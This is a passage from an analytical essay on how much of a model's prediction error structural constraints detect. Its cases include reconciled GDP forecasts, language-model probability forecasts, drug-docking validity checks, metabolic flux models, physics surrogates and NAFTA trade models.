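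No identity determines how people respond to policy. For example, none relates a child benefit to the number of births, or a school closure to the number of friends that teenagers meet elsewhere. Following every family in the country would give researchers far better data for estimating these responses, but not an equation that every correct prediction must satisfy. These responses are often the main thing people need to know when they use a model to choose policies.

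## Detected error in forecasts of social and economic events

Counting equations gives the share of directions in which an error in the model would leave a residual. Real errors may be more common in some directions than in others, so the amount of actual error the constraints detect has to be measured. Forecasts make this possible because their outcomes eventually become known. Researchers can adjust forecasts that break some constraints so that they satisfy them, then later measure how much closer the adjustment brought the forecasts to what happened.

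### Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent ones

Let p be a list of forecasts, y the list of outcomes, and q the list closest to p that satisfies every constraint. If the constraints are linear equations, replacing p with q removes exactly the detectable part of the error, so the squared error, ‖p − y‖², falls by ‖p − q‖².

Other constraints are inequalities. For example, a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5 points than by at least 1 point. For linear inequalities,

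‖p − y‖² ≥ ‖p − q‖² + ‖q − y‖²,

so the squared error falls by at least the squared distance moved. The reason is that any average of two consistent lists is also consistent. Suppose the directions from q to p and from q to y formed an angle of less than 90 degrees. A small step from q towards y would then lead to another consistent list that was closer to p, but q is already the closest.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an example in which a forecaster puts the chance of winning by at least 1 point at 40% and by at least 5 points at 50%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. The squared distance moved is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and the total squared error falls by at least that much whatever happens:

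| Result | Squared error before | Squared error after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate wins by 5 points or more | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.005 |
| The candidate wins by 1 to 5 points | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.105 |
| The candidate does neither | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.005 |

The distance therefore gives a guaranteed minimum improvement in total error before anyone knows the result, but individual forecasts can still get worse. If the candidate wins by 6 points, the first forecast improves but the second gets worse, because it dropped from 50% to 45%. Yuan and colleagues point out that the adjustment can even change a forecast that was right. If the true probabilities were 40% and 30%, the first forecast needed no change. The adjustment would still reduce the total squared distance from the true probabilities from 0.04 to 0.025, but that wouldn't help someone who cared only about the first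 question.

*On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) credits Bruno de Finetti with first proving, in 1974, that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set has a lower squared error whatever happens. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives the result for every proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. It adds that no alternative is certain to score better than a consistent forecast, so without outside information nobody can be sure of improving one, however wrong it is.

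### Australian national accounts

The cleanest measurements come from economic forecasting, where the constraints are linear equations. In *Hierarchical Forecasting*, Athanasopoulos, Gamakumara and colleagues (2020) forecast 95 quarterly series, covering Australia's gross domestic product (GDP) and its components. They extrapolated each series from its own past, so the forecasts did not have to add up. They forecast up to four quarters ahead from 94 starting dates between 1994 and 2018, then adjusted the forecasts to satisfy the accounting identities.

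To make the identities hold exactly in the data, they used current prices, because inflation-adjusted components do not add up to inflation-adjusted GDP, and they forecast the official statistical discrepancy like any other series.

Bisaglia, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020), in *Fully reconciled GDP forecasts from Income and Expenditure sides*, set out the identities. Six connect the 16 series on the income side, and 27 connect the 80 series on the expenditure side. GDP appears on both sides, which is why there are 95 series rather than 96. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2023), in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series*, reproduced the experiment and published the gains as percentages. One of their adjustments simply moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent ones, so its percentage gain is the detectable share of squared error:

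| Side of the accounts | Series | Identities | Tested share of directions | Detectable share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16 | 6 | 38% | 2.2% to 3.2% |
| Expenditure | 80 | 27 | 34% | 4.0% to 6.5% |

The ranges cover forecasts from one to four quarters ahead. If the errors had had no preferred direction, the identities would have detected over a third of the squared error, but they detected less than 7%. This is evidence against the view that real errors are easier to detect than the dimension count implies, at least for this method of forecasting. However, the figures depend on the units, and squared errors in dollars give most of the weight to the largest series.

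Part of the explanation is that some of the error was unavoidable. In the four-number economy, suppose an unexpected boom raises both consumption and income by 6. Forecasts that extrapolate from the past will underestimate both by 6, and these errors cancel in the residual. The errors from any other shock cancel too. The outcome and the best possible forecast of it (the average over everything that might happen) both satisfy the identities, so their difference lies in the null space.

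The detectable share of avoidable error is therefore higher than the table suggests, but results from adjustments with weights based on past errors put an upper limit on it. The best of these adjustments reduced squared error one quarter ahead by about 11% on the income side and 9% on the expenditure side. At least that much error was avoidable, so the detectable share was at most about 30% on the income side and 72% on the expenditure side. The expenditure limit is too high to rule out the optimistic view.

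In these adjustments, a residual can also help correct errors it does not measure. If large residuals have usually come with an overestimate of company profits, a forecaster who sees a large residual can lower the profit forecast by more than the geometry requires. On the income side, using such information raised the gain one quarter ahead from 3.2% to 10.5%. This information comes from past outcomes rather than the identities, so it would be unavailable for a policy nobody has tried.

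The gains also depended on which series was being forecast and how far ahead. When Girolimetto and Di Fonzo applied all 33 identities together, one adjustment reduced the squared error of the GDP forecast by 13% four quarters ahead but only 1% one quarter ahead. Bisaglia and colleagues found that adjusting forecasts to the nearest consistent values made the most detailed series less accurate from two quarters ahead onwards, even though the total error fell.

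### The avoidable part of a Brier score

Forecasts of single events, such as whether a bill will pass, are usually probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Even a perfect forecaster would rarely score zero. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Alice's expected score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40. In general, for a forecast p and a true probability p*,

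expected score = (p − p*)² + p*(1 − p*).

The first term is the error in the forecast, which is zero for Alice and 0.16 for Bob. The second is 0.24 for both because it comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. If a consistency check led Bob to lower the forecast to 90%, the expected score would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. This would improve the score by about 18% but remove 44% of Bob's avoidable error. A percentage change in a Brier score therefore understates the share of avoidable error removed, and by an unknown amount, since nobody observes p*.

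### Making a language model's forecasts consistent

Yuan and colleagues tested several ways to make forecasts consistent, using 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions about future events. Some questions came from prediction markets and others from sources such as economic databases, and the researchers weighted the two groups equally. The forecaster was OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, which could search for news published before each question's release.

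For each question, another language model wrote related ones, including questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must occur, and a series of events in which each implies the next. Each group averaged about seven questions, including the original. A language model checked the relationships, and the researchers reviewed 150 of the approved groups by hand and found no mistakes. GPT-5.1 then answered every question separately.

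The forecasts were so inconsistent that anyone checking them would quickly have found that something was wrong. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the root-mean-square violation was about 22 percentage points. For sets of alternatives, it was about 47 points.

Moving each group to the nearest consistent probabilities removed every violation but improved accuracy much less, lowering the Brier score by 2.79%, from 0.1517 to 0.1474. The researchers also showed GPT-5.1 each group with its initial forecasts and the constraints, and asked for its best consistent judgement. This also removed every violation but raised the Brier score by 3.98%. The mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent that, because the model could give any consistent probabilities, including ones further from the truth.

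Their own method trained a smaller language model to revise the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning for every question in the group. The training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. It lowered the Brier score by 9.32%, although some violations remained. The researchers also tried removing parts of the method:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 100% | Change in violations of ladders |
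|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to be consistent | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 answers | −6.57% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model without the consistency objective | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model with ten answers to one question instead of related questions | −8.88% | −58% | −50% |

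Without the reasoning, the trained model removed most of the violations but gained only about as much accuracy as the nearest consistent forecasts. With the reasoning but no consistency objective, it was about as accurate as the full method but left far more violations. Using ten answers to the same question, with no related questions to compare, produced nearly the full gain in accuracy. Neither of these last two versions differed significantly from the full method in accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the evidence in the reasoning and from training on past outcomes, rather than from the constraints.

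### What the 2.79% measures

The 2.79% does not measure the detectable share of error, because the Brier score includes unavoidable uncertainty and Yuan and colleagues scored only the original questions, while the adjustment changed the forecasts for the whole group. The theorem guarantees a better total score for the group, but the score on the original questions could have worsened.

The results do allow a rough upper limit on the share of avoidable error removed. On average, no forecaster can score below the unavoidable part. The most accurate method in the table scored 0.137, so the unavoidable part was probably no larger than that, and at least 0.0147 of GPT-5.1's original score was avoidable. Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts removed 0.0042, which is between 2.8% and about 29% of the avoidable error on the original questions. The upper figure is approximate because chance affected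 which events happened.

Forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 1. If they add up to 1 + r, the nearest consistent pair takes r/2 from each, so the detectable part of the squared error is r²/2. On average r² was 0.0468, so the detectable part averaged 0.0234. The Brier scores were 0.1517 for the original questions and 0.1765 for their opposites, or 0.3281 together. The detectable part was therefore about 7% of the total squared error. Subtracting the largest plausible unavoidable error, twice 0.137, from the total raises this share to at most about 43%.

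One equation relating two numbers tests half of the directions of error, but even the upper limit on the share of error detected is below half. A likely reason is that a forecaster who misjudges an event tends to misjudge its opposite by a similar amount. Someone who wrongly expects a government to fall may put the chance that it falls at 80% and the chance that it survives at 20%. Both forecasts are badly wrong, but they add up to 100%, so the equation does not detect the error.

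Enforcing this one constraint would have given an event and its opposite the same Brier score, about 0.152 based on these figures. This would have considerably improved the forecasts for the opposite events without improving those for the original questions.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

The best-known evidence for the other side compares forecasters. Paleka and colleagues measured the consistency of language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama 3.1, and tested whether the more consistent models had better Brier scores. They used 242 questions scraped from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles.

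They applied ten checks. Three are simple: an event and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 100%, two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and an event must be at least as likely as anything that implies it. Four, including the Fréchet bounds, concern events combined with "and" or "or". The other three involve conditional probabilities. For example, if a bill has a 50% chance of passing the lower house and a 40% chance of becoming law if it does, the chance of both must be 20%.

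To compare violations across checks, the researchers calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. By this measure, some violations are more serious than others of the same size. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation miss the correct total of 100% by 10 points, as do 89% and 1%, but a trader could guarantee more than five times as much profit from the second pair.

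The correlation between this measure and the Brier score varied greatly:

| Check | Scraped questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability in two steps | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. On the news questions, the correlation for negation was negative. A second measure, which expresses violations relative to the sampling noise expected from a consistent forecaster, gave higher correlations for the ten checks together, 0.85 and 0.66.

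These results are useful for choosing between forecasters whose predictions won't resolve for years, but the correlations don't measure how much of a forecaster's error is detectable. If exactly 5% of every forecaster's squared error were detectable, the size of the violations would rank the forecasters perfectly, while 95% of each one's error would go undetected. The high correlation for conditional probability is therefore compatible with a small detectable share as well as a large one.

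Paleka and colleagues note that they tested a limited selection of forecasters, so the pattern may not hold for later models, and that part of the correlation may exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they also correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge that includes no forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 on the scraped questions and 0.38 on the news questions. On the profit measure, the ten checks together predicted accuracy only somewhat better than MMLU did.

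If inconsistency caused much of the inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. The researchers tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It generates questions related to the original, asks a language model for the probability of each, calculates the consistent probabilities that a trader would use to make the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the one for the original question. They could also apply the program to its own output. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction. They did not become reliably more consistent on other checks, or reliably more accurate.

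This doesn't contradict the theorem. The consistent probabilities must improve the total score for the related questions, but the program returns only one of them, and the improvement may be in the others. Cost also limited the experiment to a few combinations of checks, so correcting for all ten might have worked better.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to satisfy the checks without becoming more accurate. In the extreme case, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, the paraphrase check and one of the conditional checks. But they expect that passing a wide variety of checks would be difficult without a consistent world model.

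### Consistent but inaccurate forecasters

Yang and colleagues measured both properties in Prophet Arena, a test of language models on questions from a prediction market, using 1,367 events that had been decided by October 2025. For events with mutually exclusive outcomes, such as which team wins a championship, they recorded how often a model's probabilities added up to 100%, within a tolerance. When one outcome implies another, as a bitcoin price above $220,000 implies one above $200,000, they recorded how often the probabilities were in the right order.

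Nearly every model scored well on both exclusive outcomes, where scores ranged from 0.993 to 0.996, and ordering, where they ranged from 0.901 to 0.999. Brier scores varied more, from 0.184 to 0.303. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score for exclusive outcomes and scored 0.987 for ordering, but its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst of any model and worse than answering 50% every time. Grok-3-Mini had the lowest ordering score, 0.901, but its Brier score of 0.189 was close to the best.

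Yuan and colleagues may have found much larger violations than those in Prophet Arena because they asked the questions differently. In Prophet Arena, a model forecasts the outcomes of an event from one shared set of news items and market prices, while in their study GPT-5.1 researched and answered each related question separately. A model that can see how the outcomes fit together can make its probabilities add up without knowing which outcome is likely. Almost every model passes the check in that setting, so passing is weak evidence of accuracy.

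A forecaster that takes all its probabilities from one world model automatically satisfies these constraints. For example, a program might simulate an election 10,000 times and count how often each event occurs. In every simulation, a candidate who wins by at least 5 points also wins by at least 1, and an event either happens or doesn't. The frequencies therefore satisfy all ten of Paleka and colleagues' conditions, even if the program gives one party twice the votes it would really receive.

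## Detected error in biological and physical predictions

If constraints detect most of the error in any field, they should in chemistry and physics, which impose far more constraints than bookkeeping does. Experiments and detailed simulations have also produced enough correct answers to test this.

### Eighteen checks on a drug molecule

Many drugs work by binding in a pocket on a protein. A docking program predicts the pose of such a molecule, meaning its position, orientation and shape in the pocket. Crystallographers have measured thousands of real poses. Researchers usually call a predicted pose accurate if the root-mean-square distance between its atoms and their measured positions is within 2 ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

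PoseBusters, a program introduced by Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), applies 18 checks to a predicted pose. Six concern the molecule's chemistry, such as whether it has kept its original atoms, bonds and handedness. Six concern its shape, such as whether every atom in certain rings lies within 0.25 Å of a common plane. The last six test for collisions, so a pose fails if a carbon atom in the drug comes closer than about 2.6 Å to one in the protein. The tolerances have to be loose because measured structures are imperfect too. An earlier survey that Buttenschoen and colleagues cite found clashes in 81 of 305 high-quality structures.

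None of the 18 checks tests whether the molecule is in the right place. If a program slides the whole molecule into an empty space beside the true pocket, the molecule still passes, because its bonds and angles stay the same and it collides with nothing. A molecule floating far outside the protein would also have passed. The suite has since grown to 26 criteria, listed in *NextTopDocker*, and one limits the distance between the molecule and the protein.

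### Accurate poses that failed

Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five deep-learning programs and two classical ones, Gold and AutoDock Vina. One test set contained 85 complexes (proteins with a molecule bound to them), most of which the learned programs had seen in training. Many of the accurate poses failed at least one check:

| Program | Accurate | Accurate and passed every check | Share of accurate poses that failed |
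|---|---|---|---|
| TankBind | 59% | 6% | 90% |
| Uni-Mol | 45% | 12% | 73% |
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% | 35% |
| Gold (classical) | 67% | 64% | 4% |
| Vina (classical) | 58% | 56% | 3% |

These failures were real errors. For instance, TankBind often got the handedness wrong, and Uni-Mol often got the bond lengths wrong. But the molecule was in the right place, so a failed check was weak evidence of a wrong position. The classical programs rarely failed, partly because their design guarantees that they pass some of the checks. They bend a molecule only at bonds that can rotate, which leaves every bond length unchanged.

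Repairing the violations still left DiffDock well behind Vina. On a harder set of 308 complexes that were new to the learned programs, DiffDock placed 38% of the molecules accurately (a figure quoted in *TEMPL*), but only 12% were both accurate and valid. Buttenschoen and colleagues then shifted the atoms of each molecule to reduce its energy, which raised the share that were both accurate and valid to about 35%. That share is still below 38%, which suggests that the repair mostly fixed molecules that were already in the right place. Vina reached 58% without any repair. Learned methods have since improved, and *SigmaDock* (2025) reports beating classical docking on the same complexes.

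### Inaccurate poses that passed

For a safety gate, an inaccurate pose that passes every check matters more than an accurate pose that fails one. Buttenschoen and colleagues' charts show failures only among accurate poses, so they do not give the rate of inaccurate poses that pass. Results for newer programs put limits on this rate. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3 and the Boltz series, predict the protein's structure and the molecule's pose together. *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of these models' predictions that were accurate and the share that were physically valid, using the PoseBusters complexes but different validity checks.

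If the shares of inaccurate and invalid predictions cover the same set of predictions, they limit how many can be both, as in the Fréchet bounds. One version of Boltz-1 steers atoms away from constraint violations during prediction. With steering, 38% of predictions were inaccurate but only 5% were invalid. Even if every invalid prediction was also inaccurate, at least 33 of every 38 inaccurate predictions (87%) passed the validity checks.

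| Model | Accurate | Physically valid | Share of inaccurate predictions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 73% | 48% | 0% to 100% |
| Boltz-1 | 62% | 28% | 0% to 74% |
| Boltz-1 with steering | 62% | 95% | 87% to 100% |
| Boltz-1 with projection | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Boltz-2 | 79% | 88% | 43% to 100% |

(The first two columns have margins of error of up to 5 percentage points, so the limits are approximate.)

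The projection in the fourth row is Chen and colleagues' own method, which moves the atoms to the nearest valid arrangement. Across the three versions of Boltz-1, the share of valid predictions rose from 28% to 100% while accuracy hardly changed.

This happened despite the many constraints. Chen and colleagues counted about 13 million for one complex with 7,082 atoms, or more than 600 for each coordinate. By the dimension count, that many independent equations would leave no coordinate free. But each constraint applies to only two or four atoms, and many require only that two atoms not be too close, so a molecule can still move as a whole through any empty space.

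*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, reports similar results. It analysed 13,396 sets of 25 predictions from seven co-folding models. The pose that the model ranked highest was wrong in about 40% of the sets, but only 6.2% of the sets contained no pose that passed the PoseBusters checks. So in at least about five sixths of the sets where the first choice was wrong, the model had produced at least one pose that passed. Failing the checks was also poor evidence of a wrong position, because 5.5% of the sets in which all 25 poses were in the right place had no pose that passed, almost the same share as among all sets.

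Some recent models still make basic chemical mistakes. In a case study of two complexes, *PoseX* (2025) found handedness errors in AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, but not in Boltz-1x, a steered version of Boltz-1. Other models make almost no errors that the checks can detect. *Pearl* (2025) reports that 85.9% of its best-of-five poses on one benchmark were accurate and 85.2% were both accurate and valid.

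### Agreement between repeated predictions

Broster and colleagues found that disagreement among a model's own answers is a much better warning sign. Co-folding models start from random noise, so they can give a different pose each time. The researchers scored each set of poses by how close the poses were to their three nearest neighbours. This score ranks a randomly chosen right prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one about 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the models' own confidence score. The top-ranked pose was right in 96% of the sets in the top tenth for agreement and 6% of those in the bottom tenth.

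This supports the optimistic view, because the method detects errors by comparing predictions only with each other. Part of the result follows from geometry, since poses within 2 Å of the true one must be close to each other, but wrong poses did not have to scatter. Agreement is not a structural constraint, because some molecules occupy several positions in a pocket and a correct model could give different answers for them. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, and 4% of the top-ranked poses in the highest-agreement group were wrong.

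More detailed physics does not necessarily do better than a list of pass-or-fail checks. *Pyrite* (2026) tested a much richer measure, an estimate of binding energy, on poses from three public co-folding models. It found that neither this estimate nor the models' own confidence ranked the poses much better than chance.

### Balanced fluxes and carbon-13

Metabolism allows a cleaner test. Flux balance analysis builds in the mass balances, so they cannot detect any error in its predictions.

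Biologists measure the real fluxes by feeding cells nutrients that contain carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon. Pathways rearrange carbon atoms in different ways, so biologists can infer how much material took each route from where the heavy atoms end up. The resulting fluxes are estimates from a fitted model, but they are the most reliable ones available.

Kaste and Shachar-Hill (2023), in *Accurate flux predictions using tissue-specific gene expression in plant metabolic modeling*, compared the two methods for the leaves of thale cress, a common laboratory plant. Many flux patterns satisfy the balances, and a standard version of flux balance analysis picks the one with the smallest total flux. In bright light its average error, weighted by the size of each flux, was 169% to 180%, meaning the errors added up to more than one and a half times the total measured flux. In dim light it was 94%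 to 103%.

The researchers then added data on how much of each enzyme the leaves, stems and roots contained, and penalized the model's use of reactions in tissues where their enzymes were relatively scarce. The error fell to 11–13% in bright light and 9–11% in dim light. Random penalties gave an average error of 201% in bright light, and swapping the leaf and root data brought no improvement, so the gain came from the biological information. Every balance held before and after the change, so the residuals could not have shown that the earlier prediction was much worse.

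Balanced predictions can also be accurate from the start. For a yeast, *Comprehensive reconstruction and evaluation of Pichia pastoris genome-scale metabolic model* found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and measured fluxes, though they differed significantly at some points. Results for the bacterium *E. coli* were worse. In two tests in *Rapid Prediction of Bacterial Heterotrophic Fluxomics Using Machine Learning and Constraint Programming*, flux balance analysis had root-mean-square errors of 11.3 and 22.5, compared with 6.5 and 5.1 for a program trained on earlier measurements.

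The location of the errors fits the view that whether an error matters depends on the decision the model is used for. *Development and experimental verification of a genome-scale metabolic model for Corynebacterium glutamicum* compares predicted and measured fluxes in another bacterium. Several reactions in the model form a cycle, and neither the balances nor the assumption of maximum growth determines how fast it runs. The predicted fluxes around this cycle disagreed with the measured ones. But the constraints and the growth assumption together did determine the net flux through these reactions, which was predicted to be 19.5 and measured at 18, so someone who needed only the net flux could have used the model safely.

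Reporting a range can also avoid the error. *High-quality genome-scale metabolic network reconstruction of probiotic bacterium Escherichia coli Nissle 1917* found that the single best prediction overestimated the sugar flowing through one pathway and underestimated it in another. When the researchers relaxed the growth assumption and calculated ranges, the ranges contained every measured flux. Wide ranges can easily contain the measured values, so this is modest evidence that the model is right.

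### Colliding copper plates

Physics should be the easiest case, because its conservation laws are exact and apply at every point in space. Jekel, Sterbentz and colleagues (2022), in *Using Conservation Laws to Infer Deep Learning Model Accuracy of Richtmyer-Meshkov Instabilities*, tested whether violations of these laws could show when a neural network was wrong. They ran 1,626 simulations of a copper plate hitting a grooved copper target at 2 kilometres per second, which makes jets of metal shoot out of the grooves. The network learned to predict density and velocity at about a million points. Each prediction took 7 milliseconds, compared with half an hour for a full simulation, so a quick test of the network's accuracy would have been useful.

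The main check was the continuity equation,

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0,

where ρ is density and u is velocity. It is a balance constraint for the mass at each point. On simulations that the network had not seen, the correlation between the size of the violation and the size of the error was only 0.08. Jekel and colleagues also measured how much the predicted total mass and momentum drifted over time, when both should have stayed constant. The correlations with error were about 0.2 for mass and 0.15 for momentum. A correlation of 0.2 means that the violations account for about 4% of the variation in error.

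They concluded that these violations were poor indicators of accuracy, though perhaps useful for choosing where to run more simulations. The experiment covered one network and one kind of collision, and the network was fairly accurate throughout. Violations might be better at distinguishing a good model from a terrible one than a good prediction from a slightly worse one.

### A constraint that locates a front

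Hansen and colleagues later found a much stronger link. They tested the method described earlier, which shifts a network's predictions until the total amount of material is exactly right. Their problems involved heat and fluids spreading along a line and increased in difficulty. In the hardest, the solution has a sharp front, with material behind it and none ahead. On the harder problems, the method reduced squared error by up to a factor of five compared with approaches that did not guarantee conservation, and located the front better. One equation for the total can therefore be very informative about the values at many points.

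One reason is that Hansen and colleagues knew the correct total at every moment from the starting conditions and the flows at the two ends, while Jekel and colleagues checked only whether the predicted total stayed constant. A network that always predicted 5% too much copper would have passed that check.

How much error conservation of mass detects also depends on whether the total mass changes with the quantity the model gets wrong. Suppose a pipe contains one unit of fluid per metre up to a front at 4 metres and none beyond it, for a total of 4 units. A model that has the density right but puts the front at 5 metres gives a total of 5, so the constraint detects the whole error. In the copper simulation, shifting a jet slightly to one side doesn't change its mass, so the constraint doesn't detect that error.

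Few models of societies resemble the pipe example. Epidemiologists rarely know the total number of infections in advance, and even if they did, they couldn't tell from it which schools or towns the infections would occur in.

### Training on the check

Jekel and colleagues also trained their network with a penalty for violating the continuity equation. The penalty reduced violations by more than a factor of 100, but accuracy barely changed. The mean absolute error on unseen simulations was 0.00558 without a penalty, 0.00554 with the best setting and 0.00621 with the largest penalty for which they reported the error. The correlation between violations and error was negligible both without the penalty (0.08) and with it (−0.06).

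When the penalty was too large, the network learned to predict zero density and zero velocity everywhere, which satisfies the continuity equation exactly. This is an extreme case, and any comparison with real data would expose the error, but it shows that a model can fully satisfy a constraint without describing the world.

When the network was trained without a penalty for breaking the conservation law, its violations at first fell as its predictions improved. After about 150 passes through the data, the violations began to grow while the predictions kept getting better. Early on, the network's errors may have been so crude that they also broke the conservation law. If so, a check could be helpful while a model is poor and become uninformative as the model improves, even if nobody trains on the check.

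Penalties do not always remove the violations either. When Hansen and colleagues added a similar equation to their network's training as a penalty, the network still did not conserve the total.

Building in a constraint can have other benefits. Chen and colleagues' model needs only two steps to make a prediction, compared with 200 for the original Boltz-1. On one benchmark, applying the projection to a two-step version without retraining gave a structural accuracy score of 0.589. Retraining with the projection raised it to 0.632, close to the original's 0.641. Chen and colleagues say this is because the network no longer has to learn to avoid violations and can specialise in accuracy. That is plausible, but they did not report a two-step version retrained without the projection, so some of the gain may have come from retraining alone.

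A model that passes all the usual checks can still have errors that a check its developers have not trained on can reveal. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes such a test of co-folding models. Researchers reversed electric charges in a protein that binds ATP, which is negatively charged, so the altered protein should have repelled it. The predicted pose did not change, and the model's confidence did not fall substantially. This is a metamorphic test of the forces that hold the molecule in place, rather than of its bond lengths.

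## Models that satisfied their constraints and failed

Governments and investors have relied on models that met every structural constraint and still predicted badly. For each case, it helps to know which constraints held, what the model got wrong, how large the error was and what observation would have revealed it. Most of these cases were included because something went wrong, so they show that a consistent model can fail but not how often this happens. Estimating the rate would require a list of all the models used for such decisions, including the ones that worked.

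### How a trade model balances

A general equilibrium model of trade describes several countries, each with households, a government and many industries that buy from one another. Policymakers have used such models since the 1980s to predict the effects of trade agreements. Modellers choose the parameters so that the model reproduces the national accounts of a real year. They then change a policy, such as setting a tariff to zero, and a computer searches for the wages and prices at which supply equals demand in every market. Every solution balances all the accounts and clears all the markets by construction.

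These constraints do not determine how strongly buyers respond to prices. Most of these models treat German cars and Japanese cars as different goods, and a parameter called the Armington elasticity sets how readily buyers switch between them. If a country removes a 10% tariff and producers keep their prices the same, an elasticity of 3 raises the ratio of imports to domestic goods by a factor of 1.1³, or 33%. An elasticity of 8 raises it by a factor of 1.1⁸, or 114%, and the accounts balance in both cases.

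Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, show how much this matters in practice. NAFTA, the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994. The researchers gave GTAP, a model that trade economists in many governments use, data from before the agreement and removed the trade barriers between the three countries. They ran it with the model's standard elasticities, which differ between industries, and with every elasticity set to 3 or to 8. These are the percentage increases in Mexico's share of US imports:

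| Industry | All elasticities 3 | Standard elasticities | All elasticities 8 | Actual, 1989–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles | 70 | 176 | 292 | 292 |
| Machinery | 36 | 81 | 128 | 141 |
| Food | 46 | 61 | 168 | 82 |
| Chemicals | 36 | 35 | 131 | 46 |

An elasticity of 8 predicted the growth in textiles almost exactly, but it predicted twice the actual growth in food and nearly three times the actual growth in chemicals. Someone with only the model's accounts would have had no reason to prefer any of the three columns.

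### Predictions for NAFTA

*An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) compared the predictions of three prominent models with what happened after NAFTA. The models "drastically underestimated" its effect on trade and missed much of the difference between industries. One of them, the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model, predicted that Canada's exports would grow by 4.3% relative to its GDP. According to Fox and colleagues, they grew by 66.7% between 1989 and 2008. The prediction was too low by a factor of about 15, although not all of that growth was due to NAFTA.

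Another of the three models, by Horacio Sobarzo, predicted how Mexico's imports from its two partners would change in each of 21 industries. In *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, Kehoe compares the predictions with the actual changes from 1989 to 2009, measured relative to Mexican GDP. The model predicted that imports would fall in nine industries, but they fell in only one of those, petroleum. It predicted a 1.8% fall in beverage imports, which rose by 189%, and a 2.7% fall in chemical imports, which rose by 218.5%. The correlation between predicted and actual changes, weighted by industry size, was −0.12, so the predictions did not help identify the industries in which imports would grow most.

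### Eight trade flows

The NAFTA models date from the early 1990s, so newer models might have done better. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, tested the standard version of GTAP on four later agreements, each with two export flows. They set all tariffs between the two partners to zero in the model and compared predicted and actual growth in each industry's exports from 2002 to 2015.

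They also tried a much simpler predictor. For each flow, they listed products from the least traded to the most traded and marked those at the bottom of the list that together made up 10% of trade. They then calculated what share of each industry's exports came from these little-traded products and predicted that industries with a higher share would grow faster. The correlations with actual growth were:

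| Exporter and importer | GTAP | Share of little-traded products |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Australia | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia to United States | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| United States to Chile | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile to United States | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| China to Chile | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Chile to China | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| China to New Zealand | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| New Zealand to China | −0.09 | 0.48 |
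| Average | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The simple predictor did better on every flow, although it doesn't require accounts to balance or markets to clear. But it can't replace the model, because it doesn't estimate how an agreement would affect wages or welfare. Kehoe himself calls the method "atheoretical".

Its success suggests that the models erred in how they treated products that were little traded before an agreement. Trade agreements often bring the fastest growth in these products, but a standard model attributes a country's low purchases of a foreign product to buyers' tastes and assumes that those tastes will last. Mexico's exports to Canada are an extreme case. Between 1992 and 2006, the little-traded products grew 206% more than GDP, compared with 56% for the rest. Such products are also numerous. Of the 1,855 products that Canada sold to Mexico, the 1,326 least traded together made up a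 tenth of the trade, the same share as the six most traded.

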